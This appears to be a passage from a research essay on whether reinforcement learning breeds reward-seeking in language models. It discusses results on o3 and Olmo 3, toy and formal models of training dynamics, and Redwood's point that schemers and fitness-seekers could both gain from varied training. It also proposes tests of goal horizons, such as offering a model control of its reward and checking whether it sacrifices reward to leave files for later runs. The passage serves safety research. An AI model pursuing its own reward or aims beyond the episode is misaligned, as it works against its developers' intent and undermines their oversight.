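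Reinforcement learning does not always have the effect seen in o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the same experiment did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, so both findings can be right.

One proposed explanation for the difference between training runs is the variety of their tasks. *Physics of RL* models a competition between skills that suit one environment and reasoning about reward, which can help in all of them. If practice in one environment carries over to the others, adding environments favours reasoning about reward, even when it is very rare at the start. The post describes this as a toy model that makes unrealistic assumptions and needs experimental tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*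 (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It tests this method on several models and training methods.

Varied training may not favour bounded goals over unbounded ones. Redwood Research points out that schemers and fitness-seekers both have a single goal that applies in every context, so both could benefit from such training. The Apollo framework covers traits in general, and applying it to goal horizons would require a way to measure them.

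Honest tests, in which developers offer a model control of its reward, come closer to measuring its goal horizon. A model with aims beyond the episode has a reason to refuse, since accepting might prevent its deployment. But a model that shares its developers' aims would also refuse, and a model that did not believe the offer might too.

Researchers could adapt the method of opposite beliefs more directly to horizons. They could teach one copy of a model that files it leaves behind will reach later runs, and another that a reset deletes them, while keeping the reward for the current task the same. If only the copy that expected the files to last gave up reward to write them, its behaviour would depend on consequences after the episode. The researchers would also have to stop that copy from inferring that graders reward useful files. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem in early trials,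 where models that learned what one authority preferred assumed that others agreed.
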